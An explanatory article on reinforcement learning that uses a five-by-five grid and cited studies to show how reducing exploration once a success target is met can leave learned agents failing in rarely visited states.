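# Rare-state failures in learned agents after exploration is reduced

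## How a learning agent explores, and what makes a state rare

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, which measures how well the step went. The agent is never shown the correct action. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, call this the most important difference from supervised learning, where a program learns from worked examples. After acting, the agent knows its reward and its new situation, but it has to try other actions to find out which would have been best in the long run.

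Agents usually explore a lot early in training and less later, and some training rules cut exploration as soon as the agent reaches a target success rate. But an agent can succeed in almost every test and still fail completely in situations it seldom or never entered during training.

### A grid of twenty-five cells

In this example, an agent moves through a grid with five rows, A to E from top to bottom, and five columns, 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in C1, in the middle of the left edge, and has three actions: "straight" moves it one cell right, "up" moves it one cell right and one up, and "down" moves it one cell right and one down. An action that would take the agent off the grid moves it straight instead. Reaching the goal, C5, gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. Each episode, or run from start to finish, ends after four moves, when the agent reaches column 5. The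 layout simplifies a grid that also contains a wall, from *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018).

Each cell is a state, which is the agent's situation at one time step, limited to what affects what happens next. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, or for assigning a probability to each action. "Always go straight" is a policy, and so is "pick one of the three actions at random".

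To improve its policy, the agent can estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action there and then follows its policy. Most methods multiply a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, so later rewards count for slightly less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

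Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with one estimate for every pair of state and action, and corrects one entry after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In this formula, s is the agent's state before the action, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest current estimate among the actions a′ available in s′. The sum r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value, and the bracket is the difference between this and the old estimate. The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference added to the old estimate.

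Suppose all entries start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1, and the agent happens to go straight four times. The first three moves change nothing, because they give no reward and lead to cells whose estimates are still 0. The fourth sets Q(C4, straight) to 1. If the agent repeats the route, the second episode sets Q(C3, straight) to 0.9, the third sets Q(C2, straight) to 0.81, and the fourth sets Q(C1, straight) to about 0.73. Murphy gets the same 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for a corridor of three cells, with the value moving back one cell per episode.

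Every other entry in the table is still 0. Some of those zeros are correct, such as those for A4, where no action reaches the goal. Others are wrong, such as the one for going up from C1, because the agent can still come back down and reach C5. The agent hasn't tried the actions from A4 or going up from C1, so the table doesn't show which zeros are correct.

### Why the agent cannot just take the best-looking action

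The greedy action is the one the agent currently estimates to be best. After the four episodes above, a purely greedy agent goes straight from C1 every time. If the grid were changed so that the bottom-right corner, E5, gave a reward of 2, the agent could get there by going down twice and then straight twice. It never would, because its estimate from C1 is 0.73 for "straight" and 0 for "down", and only taking "down" could change the estimate for "down".

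Kaelbling and colleagues describe the same trap with a row of gambling machines. An unlucky early run on the best machine can make it look worse than a mediocre one, and a greedy player then leaves it "starved of data". They add that settling too early does more harm the longer the agent goes on playing. Starting all estimates high makes the trap less likely, though still possible, because an untried action looks good until experience lowers its estimate.

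The usual way to make an agent explore is to add randomness to its choice of actions. An ε-greedy agent takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. The random action can also be the greedy one, so with three actions and ε = 0.3 the agent takes the greedy action 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. Kaelbling and colleagues object that when the agent experiments, it is no more likely to try a promising alternative than a hopeless one.

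Softmax exploration, also called Boltzmann exploration, takes the estimates into account. It chooses action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / T) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / T)

where the sum runs over all actions a′ and T is a temperature. A high temperature makes the choice nearly uniform, and a temperature close to 0 makes it nearly greedy. Murphy compares the two rules for a choice between two actions. At temperature 1, softmax splits 45% to 55% when the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, and 12% to 88% when they are 4 and 6. An ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1 splits 5% to 95% in both cases. What counts as a high temperature depends on the size of the rewards. In C1, with estimates of 0.73, 0 and 0, an agent at T = 1 goes straight about half the time, and at T = 0.1 it does so 99.9% of the time.

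A common measure of how much randomness is left is policy entropy:

H = −Σ π(a | s) · log π(a | s)

With natural logarithms and three actions, the entropy is 1.10 when all three are equally likely, 0.64 for the ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.3, and 0 when one action is certain. Entropy matters most for methods that adjust the policy's probabilities directly and have no separate ε, because they explore only through the spread of the policy. Murphy notes that designers commonly add an entropy term to the training objective to keep the policy from becoming deterministic.

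Reducing exploration over time is useful because an agent with a fixed ε keeps wasting a fixed share of its moves long after it has learned what to do, and any of those moves can make it miss the goal. Murphy mentions gradually lowering ε to 0 as the fix, and the convergence proofs cover this under a condition called GLIE, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". But according to *The many faces of optimism* (2008), the time that ε-greedy and softmax exploration need may grow exponentially with the number of states.

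### The policy decides what the agent sees

The visitation distribution is the share of time, or of episodes, that an agent spends in each state under a given policy and environment. There are several formal versions. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a discounted sum over time steps t:

d(s) = Σ γᵗ · Pr(Sₜ = s)

where Sₜ is the state at step t, the environment draws the first state, and the policy draws the actions. Murphy multiplies the sum by 1 − γ so that the shares add up to one. For tasks that never end, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the stationary distribution, which is the long-run share of time in each state. In a grid that takes four moves to cross, counting episodes is enough.

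The only way to reach cell A3, in the top row, from C1 is to go up twice in a row, passing through B2. If E5 again gives no reward and the agent has learned to go straight from C1 and to do something other than "up" in B2, it enters A3 only when it makes two random "up" moves in a row, which has probability (ε/3)².

| ε | Share of episodes that enter A3 |
|---|---|
| 1 (every action random) | 1 in 9 |
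| 0.3 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.03 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0 | none |

The environment is the same in all four rows. Cutting ε tenfold, from 0.3 to 0.03, cuts visits to A3 a hundredfold. In a larger grid, the same change would cut visits to a cell three random moves off the usual path a thousandfold. As ε falls, states far from the usual path therefore become rare quickly, and before states closer to it.

In most tasks there is also an opposite effect, where a better policy reaches states that a clumsy one can't. The grid doesn't show this because every policy crosses it in four moves. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an early random policy that stays close to the starting states, and an improving one that meets new states further away. The data therefore shift throughout training, as some states appear and others become less frequent. *Live in the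 Moment* (2022) plots the state visitation distributions of policies from different points in training for HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated legged robots, and the distributions look very different.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues sort states by how likely a policy is to reach them, using a small probability threshold α. On-policy states are those the agent enters with probability above α when it follows its learned policy from a permitted start. Off-policy states are those that don't meet this condition but that some other policy would enter with probability above α. Unreachable states are valid states that no policy enters with probability above α in the training environment.

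For an agent that always goes straight, the grid divides like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | unreachable | unreachable | off-policy | off-policy | off-policy |
| B | unreachable | off-policy | off-policy | off-policy | off-policy |
| C | on-policy (start) | on-policy | on-policy | on-policy | on-policy (goal) |
| D | unreachable | off-policy | off-policy | off-policy | off-policy |
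| E | unreachable | unreachable | off-policy | off-policy | off-policy |

C3 is on-policy, A3 is off-policy, and A1, the top-left corner, is unreachable because every episode starts in C1 and every move goes right. An agent placed in A1 could still reach the goal with two "down" moves and two "straight" ones, and Witty and colleagues make the same point about the upper left corner of their own grid. They require that a state be valid under the rules of the environment. A screen of random pixels is therefore not a fair test of a game-playing agent, but a legal position that never arises in training is. Their trained agents often failed this test in the video game Amidar.

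These classes describe only the finished policy. An agent may have entered A3 hundreds of times while ε was high, and Witty and colleagues warn that an evaluator without access to the training episodes can't tell whether it did. A state is "rare", by contrast, if training episodes enter it with very small or zero probability. Unreachable states are always rare, but whether an off-policy state is rare depends on how much the agent explored and for how long.

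The term "off-policy" can also describe a learning algorithm. Textbooks call Q-learning off-policy because it can learn from actions that some other policy chose. This use of the term describes the learning rule and has no bearing on which states are off-policy.

### Two ways for a state to be rare

A3 is rare because of the agent's own choices. The environment allows the agent to enter A3 at any time, and the agent visits it more often again when exploration is increased.

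A state can also be rare because the environment seldom produces it. Suppose one episode in a thousand starts in A1 and the rest start in C1. A1 is now reachable, but the agent's actions cannot make it more frequent. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (2021) studies a similar problem, where the events that can bring a reward occur independently of the agent's actions, and the policy matters only once such an event occurs. The paper compares a gradient-based learning method with an evolutionary one. Their results are similar when every event is significant, but diverge as significant events become rarer.

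The two causes need different remedies. Raising ε does not increase the number of episodes that start in A1; that requires running more episodes or changing how they start. The two causes also compound. In 10,000 episodes, about ten start in A1. With ε = 0.3, the agent should try any particular non-greedy action there about once. With ε = 0.03, the expected number is 0.1, so the agent will probably never try that action there. If the greedy action in A1 is bad, the agent has almost no chance of learning that.

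Neither kind of rarity lowers the success rate much. An agent that fails every time it starts in A1 and succeeds every time it starts in C1 has a success rate of 99.9%. The always-straight agent in the original grid has a success rate of 100%, but it enters only five of the twenty-five cells. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that an agent can handle the states that it rarely or never entered in training.

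## Rules that cut exploration when a performance target is met

Performance-triggered reduction lowers exploration when a measured success rate or reward reaches a target. The usual alternative is a schedule that lowers exploration over training time, regardless of how well the agent is doing.

### Schedules based on elapsed time

A linear schedule lowers ε by the same amount after every episode. *TempoRL* (2021), a paper on agents that learn when to act as well as how, tests a logarithmic schedule and a linear one that takes ε from 1 to 0 over 10,000 episodes. Both hurt performance, because agents explored too much under the linear schedule and too little under the logarithmic one.

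A geometric schedule, also called exponential decay, multiplies ε by a constant d between 0 and 1 at every update. *Reinforcement learning to design near-perfect acoustic absorbers* (2026) uses a version with a floor, so that the agent never stops exploring completely:

ε ← max(ε_min, ε · d)

If ε starts at 1 and the floor is 0.01, ε reaches the floor after 44 updates with d = 0.9 and after 459 with d = 0.99.

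Finding a good d takes trial and error. *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) applies deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, to CartPole, a standard test where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent learned only in the early iterations and got stuck with a mediocre policy when ε fell too quickly, while random actions kept the rewards low when it fell too slowly. The best d was 0.9999, which halves ε about every 6,900 iterations.

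That factor may not suit another problem. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) compares factors from 0.90 to 0.99 on two versions of the same task. With 64 possible actions, the factor made no difference, but with 1,024, the agent did better when ε stayed high for longer.

### Exploring less as success rises

In *Self-regulating action exploration in reinforcement learning* (2012), Teng, Tan and Tan argue that an agent needs to explore only while its success rate is low, so exploration should be inversely proportional to the success rate. The length of training then adjusts as well. They tested the idea on a row of gambling machines and in simulated air combat, and report that the agent can find optimal policies with the right amount of training.

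One simple rule sets ε = 1 − p, where p is the success rate over recent episodes. An agent that succeeds half the time has an ε of 0.5, and one that succeeds 99% of the time has an ε of 0.01.

This rule can lower ε even when the agent learns nothing. In the five-by-five grid, suppose the agent has learned to go straight along the middle row and to return to that row from anywhere else. With ε = 0.3, it reaches the goal in 78% of episodes and fails in the rest because of random moves, so the rule lowers ε to 0.22. With fewer random moves, the success rate rises to about 85%, so ε falls to about 0.15, then to 0.11, and so on towards 0. Measuring success in separate test episodes without random moves wouldn't help, because the agent would score 100% and ε would drop to 0 at once.

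The preprint *RBED* (Maroti, 2019), short for "Reward Based Epsilon Decay", proposes a rule that lowers ε in small steps. After each episode, if the total reward is at least as high as a threshold, the rule lowers ε by one step and raises the threshold by one step. Otherwise, it changes neither.

In Maroti's version of CartPole, an episode can score at most 200, and the agent solves the task when it averages at least 195 over 100 consecutive episodes. Maroti starts ε at 1 and the threshold at 0. Each time the agent meets the threshold, ε falls by 1/195 and the threshold rises by 1, so ε reaches 0 after 195 reductions. When the threshold is 100, for example, ε is about 0.49.

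Maroti reports that, averaged over 20 runs, this rule improved the agent's ability to solve the task within 500 episodes by more than 500% compared with exponential decay. Exponential decay seldom solved the task, but was faster when it did. Maroti does not state the decay rate of the exponential schedule, and results on CartPole depend on that rate, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the new rule.

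The rule also has a weakness, because a single lucky episode is enough to lower ε. If an agent reaches the current threshold in only one episode out of 20, ε will still fall after about 20 episodes on average, even though 95% of episodes are below the threshold. In CartPole the rising threshold limits this problem, because ε reaches 0 only after 195 episodes that meet the threshold, and the last of them must score at least 194. But in a task like the grid, where an episode earns either 0 or 1, the threshold can't rise gradually. The designer would have to lower ε after every success, lucky or not, or measure a success rate over many episodes.

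### A minimum level of randomness

GAGE, the method in *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measures goal achievement g, the reward the agent collects for the actual goal divided by the maximum available. It excludes auxiliary rewards, which designers add to guide learning, because an agent can collect those without doing the task. It uses a moving average of g over episodes, so one lucky episode matters less.

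GAGE sets a minimum level of randomness, and the policy can be more random than this. For continuous actions, such as the movement of a robot's joint, the policy draws each action from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The minimum for σ is

σ_LB = σ0 · (1 − g)

where σ0 is a constant that the designer chooses. With σ0 = 0.5 and actions between −1 and 1, σ must be at least 0.5 when g is 0, at least 0.25 when g is 0.5, and at least 0.05 when g is 0.9.

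For a choice among K separate actions, the network gives each action a score, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. GAGE limits the logit range, the gap between the highest and lowest score. With L0 as the largest range allowed at g = 0 and L1 as the largest allowed at g = 1, the limit is

L = L0 + (L1 − L0) · g

If the network's scores are further apart than L, GAGE divides them all by the same number until they fit. Every action then has a probability of at least

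e^(−L) / (e^(−L) + K − 1)

Yan and colleagues find that an L1 of about 15 is enough in practice. The table shows the calculation for four actions, with L0 set to 1 for illustration.

| Goal achievement g | Largest logit range L | Minimum probability of an action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 9 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 1 in 8,900 |
| 0.9 | 13.6 | 1 in 2.4 million |
| 1 | 15 | 1 in 10 million |

The minimum probability falls exponentially as the limit on the range rises linearly, so an agent halfway to its performance target has already lost most of its guaranteed exploration.

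Yan and colleagues write that exploration never vanishes under GAGE. This is true for discrete actions, but the minimum is only 1 in 10 million. If an action has that probability in some state, an agent that enters the state 100,000 times has about a 1% chance of ever trying the action there. For continuous actions, the minimum is exactly 0 when g is 1.

Dividing the logits spreads the extra randomness differently from ε-greedy, which adds the same amount of probability to every action. In one example with four actions, the least likely action starts at a probability of 0.001. Mixing in uniform randomness raises it to 0.14, while dividing the logits, as GAGE does, raises it to 0.10 for the same total entropy. Yan and colleagues prefer GAGE's method because the least likely actions often end the episode or bring a penalty.

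### Results on simulated robots

Yan and colleagues designed five difficult tasks for simulated robots, including a humanoid that turns cartwheels and a robot dog that crosses a balance beam. They added GAGE to PPO, a widely used learning method that adjusts the policy's probabilities directly, and trained each version five times. With σ0 = 0.5, GAGE solved all five tasks, while PPO with default settings failed. Tuning PPO's entropy bonus for each task substantially improved its performance on four of the five, but GAGE still did better.

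The plots of σ suggest why. Standard PPO reduced σ soon after training began, when the agent could already earn reward by staying upright or saving energy. The robot dog's task was to move forward, but it learned to stand still on the beam and then stopped exploring. With GAGE, σ fell only as the robots learned the intended behaviour.

In a second set of experiments, Yan and colleagues added GAGE to SAC, another standard method, on 12 humanoid tasks. Final returns (total rewards per episode) were similar on most tasks and higher on three. On walking and running, GAGE matched the performance of a tuned version of MaxInfoSAC, a competing method, with 40% as many training steps.

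GAGE was also less sensitive than tuned PPO to the choice of rewards. On a task where a humanoid dribbles a ball, tuned PPO earned about nine times as much reward when the penalty weight on large movements was 0.01 as when it was 0.04. GAGE worked reliably on all five tasks for weights from 0.005 to 0.04.

When the maximum return is unknown, the designer has to estimate it to set the target. Yan and colleagues tried estimates from 0.1 to 10 times the return of the best tuned PPO agent. With estimates of 0.1 and 0.25 times that return, GAGE failed to learn anything useful on four of the five tasks, probably because a low target makes g reach 1 while the agent still performs badly. This removes the minimum for σ, and because GAGE replaces PPO's entropy bonus, nothing else in the training objective rewards randomness. An estimate of 10 times the PPO agent's return kept the policy too random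 to settle.

### Whether exploration can increase again

Oh, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, control a different form of exploration. Their agents work in teams and earn a bonus for reaching novel states. A number β, the weight of the bonus, depends on a moving average R of the team's return:

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · S(κ · (R_target − R))

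Here S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and κ sets how sharply β changes around the target. When R is far below the target, β is close to its maximum. At the target it is halfway between its limits, and far above the target it is close to its minimum, which is greater than 0. If the team's return drops, β rises again.

The rules differ in what they lower and in whether the reduction is permanent:

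| Rule | What is measured | What goes down | By how much | Can it go up again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 − p | Success rate over recent episodes | ε | As much as p rises | Yes, if p falls |
| RBED | Reward in the last episode | ε | 1/195 per reduction in CartPole | No |
| GAGE | Moving average of goal achievement | Minimum randomness | Depends on g | Yes, if g falls |
| Return-conditioned bonus | Moving average of team return | Weight of the novelty bonus | Follows an S-shaped curve | Yes, if the return falls |

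The entry for GAGE follows from the formula for σ_LB. The paper's pseudocode for SAC instead multiplies the existing minimum by 1 − g after every episode. This is probably a notation error, but in code that copies it literally, the minimum could never rise.

A time-based schedule can also raise exploration again. Yan and colleagues tested one called cosine annealing with warm restarts, which divides training into four equal cycles and raises σ again at the start of each, whether or not performance has fallen. A reversible performance-triggered rule restores exploration only if the measured average drops, so a failure too rare to lower the average noticeably won't trigger it.

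### The case for performance-triggered rules

The main practical advantage of these rules is that they need less manual tuning. A designer often knows what counts as success but not how many episodes an agent will need to reach it. Maroti points out that the settings of a reward-based rule depend more on the task than on the agent, so fast and slow learners explore at similar rates when they reach the same level of performance.

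GAGE's advantage over a well-chosen time schedule is smaller than the headline results suggest. When Yan and colleagues lowered σ directly from 0.8 to 0 along a cosine curve, the result often matched GAGE on individual tasks, though GAGE was best across the whole set and didn't need a schedule chosen for each task. Adjusting exploration by performance doesn't always help. Yan and colleagues also trained groups of eight agents and repeatedly changed each agent's entropy bonus according to the returns, but this method did worse than the best fixed bonus.

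The second argument is that exploration shouldn't fall before there is evidence of learning. A time schedule can leave a slow learner with little exploration and a bad policy. The robot dog on the beam shows that this can also happen without a schedule, when the learning method itself reduces randomness too early. A performance-triggered rule protects against both, as long as the target is high enough and measures the right thing. On a tightrope task, three of five PPO runs with one setting learned to stand still and save energy, which earned deceptively high returns. Under a rule based on total return, this would have counted as progress, whereas GAGE's goal achievement stayed low.

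Random actions also cause failures. In the grid example above, they account for all of the agent's failures at ε = 0.3, and the agent never fails at ε = 0. The harm depends on when the random action happens. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on training robot arms, notes that randomness does little harm while an arm moves through free space but can make it miss a grasp. Once an agent is competent, removing random actions makes it more reliable.

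### One average for many states

All of these rules depend on a score for whole episodes, usually averaged over several episodes. The episodes come from the agent's current policy and current starting states, so rare states barely affect the score. When the score meets the target, the rule reduces exploration in every state at once, including states where the agent has never tried more than one action.

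*Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* rejects the success rate as a control signal because it is an average over a task and lags behind the policy, since the result comes only at the end of an episode. The paper also warns that a rule driven by success would favour tasks where success is easy to raise. Hard tasks return mostly penalties, and a penalty rules out one bad action without showing which action is good. Its argument is about whole tasks, but it should apply at least as strongly to rare states within a task, which have no success rate of their own.

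The experiments behind these rules don't test for failures in rare states. Teng and colleagues used a row of gambling machines, which has only one state, and an air combat scenario, where they measured whether the agent found an optimal policy and how much training it needed. Maroti tested only CartPole and measured only rewards, but could have checked for these failures simply by starting the trained agent with the pole already tilted or the cart near the edge of its track. Oh and colleagues compared team returns on seven benchmarks.

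Yan and colleagues come closest to testing whether a trained robot can cope with situations it seldom met. They fed identical observations to 11 saved versions of each policy and plotted the probability of every action for one joint. PPO's probabilities collapsed onto a few neighbouring actions early in training, while GAGE kept all 11 actions likely until the agent began to earn substantial goal rewards. The plots show how the policy's randomness changes during training, but no experiment in the main text tests how the trained robot copes with rare situations. Yan and colleagues also say that they designed GAGE mainly for deterministic environments with frequent rewards.

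Exploration can also be adjusted separately for each state. *The Exploration-Exploitation Dilemma Revisited* (Yan, Gan and colleagues, 2024) presents AdaZero, in which one network redraws each screen of a video game and another estimates how real the redrawn screen looks. If it looks real, the program treats the state as mastered and shrinks the exploration bonus there. A familiar screen can therefore lose its bonus while an unfamiliar one keeps it, whatever the average return is. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, AdaZero raised PPO's average return from 440 to 6,630. But the agent may still choose a bad action on a screen that the network can redraw convincingly. The agent also has to reach a state before it can earn a bonus for it.

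## How rare states drop out of training while the success rate stays high

The success rate is an average, so an agent can fail every time in a rare situation and still reach the target that triggers a cut in exploration. After the cut, what the agent can learn in that situation depends on how it gets there and whether it is still learning.

### The failure rate as a sum

Sort training episodes into groups by the situation that arises in them, and put an episode with several situations under the rarest one. Let pᵢ be the share of episodes in group i, and fᵢ the probability that the agent fails in such an episode. The overall failure rate is

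F = Σ pᵢ · fᵢ

Suppose a situation arises in a share p of episodes. An agent that always fails in that situation but succeeds in all other episodes has a success rate of 1 − p, so it can meet any target up to that rate. If p is 2%, it can meet a target of 98%.

The formula also gives an upper limit on how often the agent fails in each situation. No term can be larger than the whole sum, so fᵢ is at most F / pᵢ. With an overall failure rate of 2%, the agent fails at most 20% of the time in a situation that makes up 10% of episodes. In a situation that makes up 2% of episodes or fewer, the agent could fail every time and the overall success rate could still be 98%.

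An agent can also meet a target for average reward while failing in a small share of episodes. In the current version of CartPole, an episode earns one point per time step, up to 500, and Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documentation gives a reward threshold of 475. An agent could drop the pole almost immediately in about 5% of episodes and still reach the threshold if it scored 500 in the rest.

F can also fall without any learning, because lowering ε makes pᵢ smaller for any state that the agent enters only through random moves.

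### How often the measurement misses a situation

Training rules usually measure success over a limited number of episodes, such as the last 100. If episodes are independent and each has probability p of containing a given rare state, the chance that none of n episodes contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of episodes with the situation | Expected success rate if the agent always fails there | Chance that 100 episodes miss it | Chance that 2,000 episodes miss it |
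|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 13% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90% | 13.5% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99% | 82% |

With p = 2%, 13% of windows have a success rate of 100%, and another 27% contain exactly one failure. So 40% of windows meet a 99% target, even though the agent's true success rate is below it.

Checking the success rate after every episode gives a lucky streak many chances to trigger the cut in exploration. An agent that fails at random in 2% of episodes needs about 330 episodes on average to produce 100 successes in a row. Even a target of 100% over 100 episodes would therefore be met fairly soon, and if the rule makes the cut permanent, later failures can't reverse it.

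The last column matters for learning as well as measurement. If a situation arises in 0.1% of episodes, an agent that trains for 2,000 episodes has a 13.5% chance of never meeting it.

A high success rate can also weaken learning from the failures that remain. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that learns from right and wrong answers to maths problems. The training method samples 16 answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group average. If all 16 are correct, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of 95%, this happens 44% of the time.

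Kim and colleagues trained a model on 2,147 problems that it almost always solved. Ordinary training raised its average score on five benchmarks only from 40.6% to 40.7%. They then started the model partway through its own wrong answers to those problems, at points where it recovered about half the time. This raised the score to 44.5%, which suggests that the model could learn from its failures but seldom failed during ordinary training.

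### A robot that reached its average target too early

In *BlinkMimic*, Chen (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to follow 40 recorded motions averaging 3.7 minutes each. The score for each motion runs from 0 to 1 and stops accumulating when the robot first fails. Chen required a mean score of at least 0.82 and no failures in 160 test runs, at three consecutive checkpoints.

Over three training runs, the mean score reached 0.82 after an average of about 1,420 iterations, but the first of the three checkpoints without failures came after about 2,070. A rule based only on the mean would have triggered while some motions still failed. The mean later settled at about 0.86. If 39 of the 40 motions scored 0.86 and the other failed from its first frame, the mean would still be above 0.82.

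The last failures occurred at a few states that the robot reached only after minutes of following a motion. The robot could learn the hardest motion quickly when it trained on that motion alone, but when it trained on all 40 motions, the states just before the difficult part received only about 1% of the practice.

Chen also tried starting 15% of training episodes near places where the robot had failed in tests. Late in training, the three runs with this change had 9 failures in total and the three without it had 18, but the runs without it met the full target slightly sooner. The experiment with the hardest motion alone is better evidence that lack of practice was the problem.

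### States that only random moves reach

Chen's robot reaches the difficult part whenever it follows the motion for long enough. Other states lie off the agent's usual path, and the agent reaches them only by choosing actions it estimates to be worse.

Suppose an agent has four actions and can enter a state only by taking k particular non-greedy actions in a row, starting at a particular point in the episode. As for cell A3 in the grid, the probabilities multiply, so the whole sequence has probability (ε/4)ᵏ. For k = 3, this gives:

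| ε | Chance per episode | Average number of episodes per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 4 in 10,000 | 2,400 |
| 0.1 | about 1.6 in 100,000 | 64,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1.6 in 100 million | 64 million |

In the next 10,000 episodes, the agent would enter the state about four times at ε = 0.3 and almost certainly never at ε = 0.01. If the detour could start at any of 100 points, it would be roughly 100 times as likely, but at ε = 0.01 the agent would still enter the state only about once every 640,000 episodes.

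*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) shows the same effect in an open grid where the greedy policy goes straight down from the top. For ε up to 0.5, the agent was extremely unlikely to leave a narrow band around that path. Even when every action was random, it took many steps to reach the bottom corners, because random moves rarely continue in one direction. Every path still has some probability, which satisfies the convergence theorems, but a training run of ordinary length is too short to cover the unlikely ones.

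### When the environment still produces the state

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) studies rare states that only the environment produces, such as when a gust of wind tips a robot over. Lowering ε doesn't change how often these events happen, but the agent tries fewer different actions when they do.

If the greedy action is clearly bad, the agent can learn to stop choosing it without exploring. Suppose a certain state occurs in 0.1% of episodes, and any action there ends the episode. The agent estimates action X at 0.9, action Y at 0.6 and a third action at 0, but X actually always gives a reward of 0 and Y always gives 1. With ε = 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, each try of X lowers its estimate by 10%. After four tries the estimate is 0.59, so the agent switches to Y. This takes about 4,000 episodes on average.

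An adequate action is harder to replace. Suppose X instead always gives 0.7, perhaps because it reaches the goal slowly, and the agent estimates it correctly. Y still gives 1, but the agent still estimates it at 0.6. With ε = 0, the agent never tries Y, because its estimate for X stays at 0.7. With ε = 0.01, it tries Y about once in 300 visits, or once in 300,000 episodes. Raising Y's estimate above 0.7 takes three tries, or about 900,000 episodes, compared with 30,000 at ε = 0.3. If slow arrivals count as successes, the success rate doesn't reveal the problem.

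An agent that acts on its estimates corrects those that are too high, but it needs exploration to correct those that are too low (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021, *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Psychologists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) gives the example of people who return to restaurants they like and avoid those where they had a bad meal, so they seldom find out when a bad meal was an exception.

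In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out when a purely greedy learner can get stuck in this way. They mainly study "bandits", problems like the row of gambling machines. A decoy is an action that is worse than the true best action but would be the best under some other set of rewards that the learner considers possible. Its average reward is the same in both cases, so trying it again can't reveal the mistake. Slivkins and colleagues prove that a greedy learner has some probability, possibly very small, of choosing a decoy forever.

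Without a decoy, the greedy learner eventually succeeds. In the example above, X would not be a decoy if the agent knew that the best action in every state gives 1, because it could then infer from a steady reward of 0.7 that a better action exists.

Exploration before the cut reduces the risk but may not remove it. Suppose one action always returns a reward of 0.5, while another returns 1 three times out of four and 0 otherwise. If the agent tries each once and then becomes greedy, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the better action returns 0 and the agent never tries it again. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the same probability for its own two-action example.

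*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) summarises proofs that more early tries reduce the risk of a greedy learner abandoning an action for good, but that the risk can remain substantial even after many tries. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) includes an exercise to prove that, after a fixed number of early tries of each action, the probability of this is at least proportional to the gap between the actions' average rewards. This can't hold for an unlimited number of tries, since enough of them would identify the better action, but a learner gets few tries in a rare state.

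Greedy learning works well in some problems. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) finds that it is more likely to succeed when rewards are less noisy, there are fewer actions, and each good action is the best one in a larger share of situations. Ordinary variety in the situations the agent meets then leads it to try different actions without deliberate exploration.

Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learning works when situations vary enough and each action's reward is a linear function of the situation's features. When they assume only that similar situations have similar rewards, greedy learning fails in almost all cases. Variety among common situations therefore helps in a rare one only if the same relationship between features and reward holds there.

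Even when the agent can correct a bad action, the correction may take a long time. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that most driving data contain little information about the rare events that matter for safety, and that the amount of data needed often grows sharply as those events become rarer. In the example above, it takes 200 episodes to see four bad outcomes when p is 2%, and 40,000 when p is 0.01%.

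### When only the agent's own moves lead there

If the agent can reach a state only by deviating from its greedy policy, it almost stops visiting that state once exploration is reduced. It then stops correcting even clearly bad actions there, because it almost never experiences their results.

Losing a rare state from training does no harm as long as deployment matches training and the agent doesn't need that state. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* calls a state irrelevant if no optimal policy reaches it from any permitted start. A policy can choose any action in irrelevant states and still be optimal from every permitted start. In one example, a car must get around a bend as fast as possible. The car can reach 9,115 states from the starting line, but only 599 of them by following an optimal policy.

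The chapter compares two methods on this track. One updates its estimates for every state, and the other, real-time dynamic programming, updates only the states that its greedy policy visits. Both produced policies that finished in 14 to 15 steps on average. Real-time dynamic programming needed about half as many updates and never updated about 290 states.

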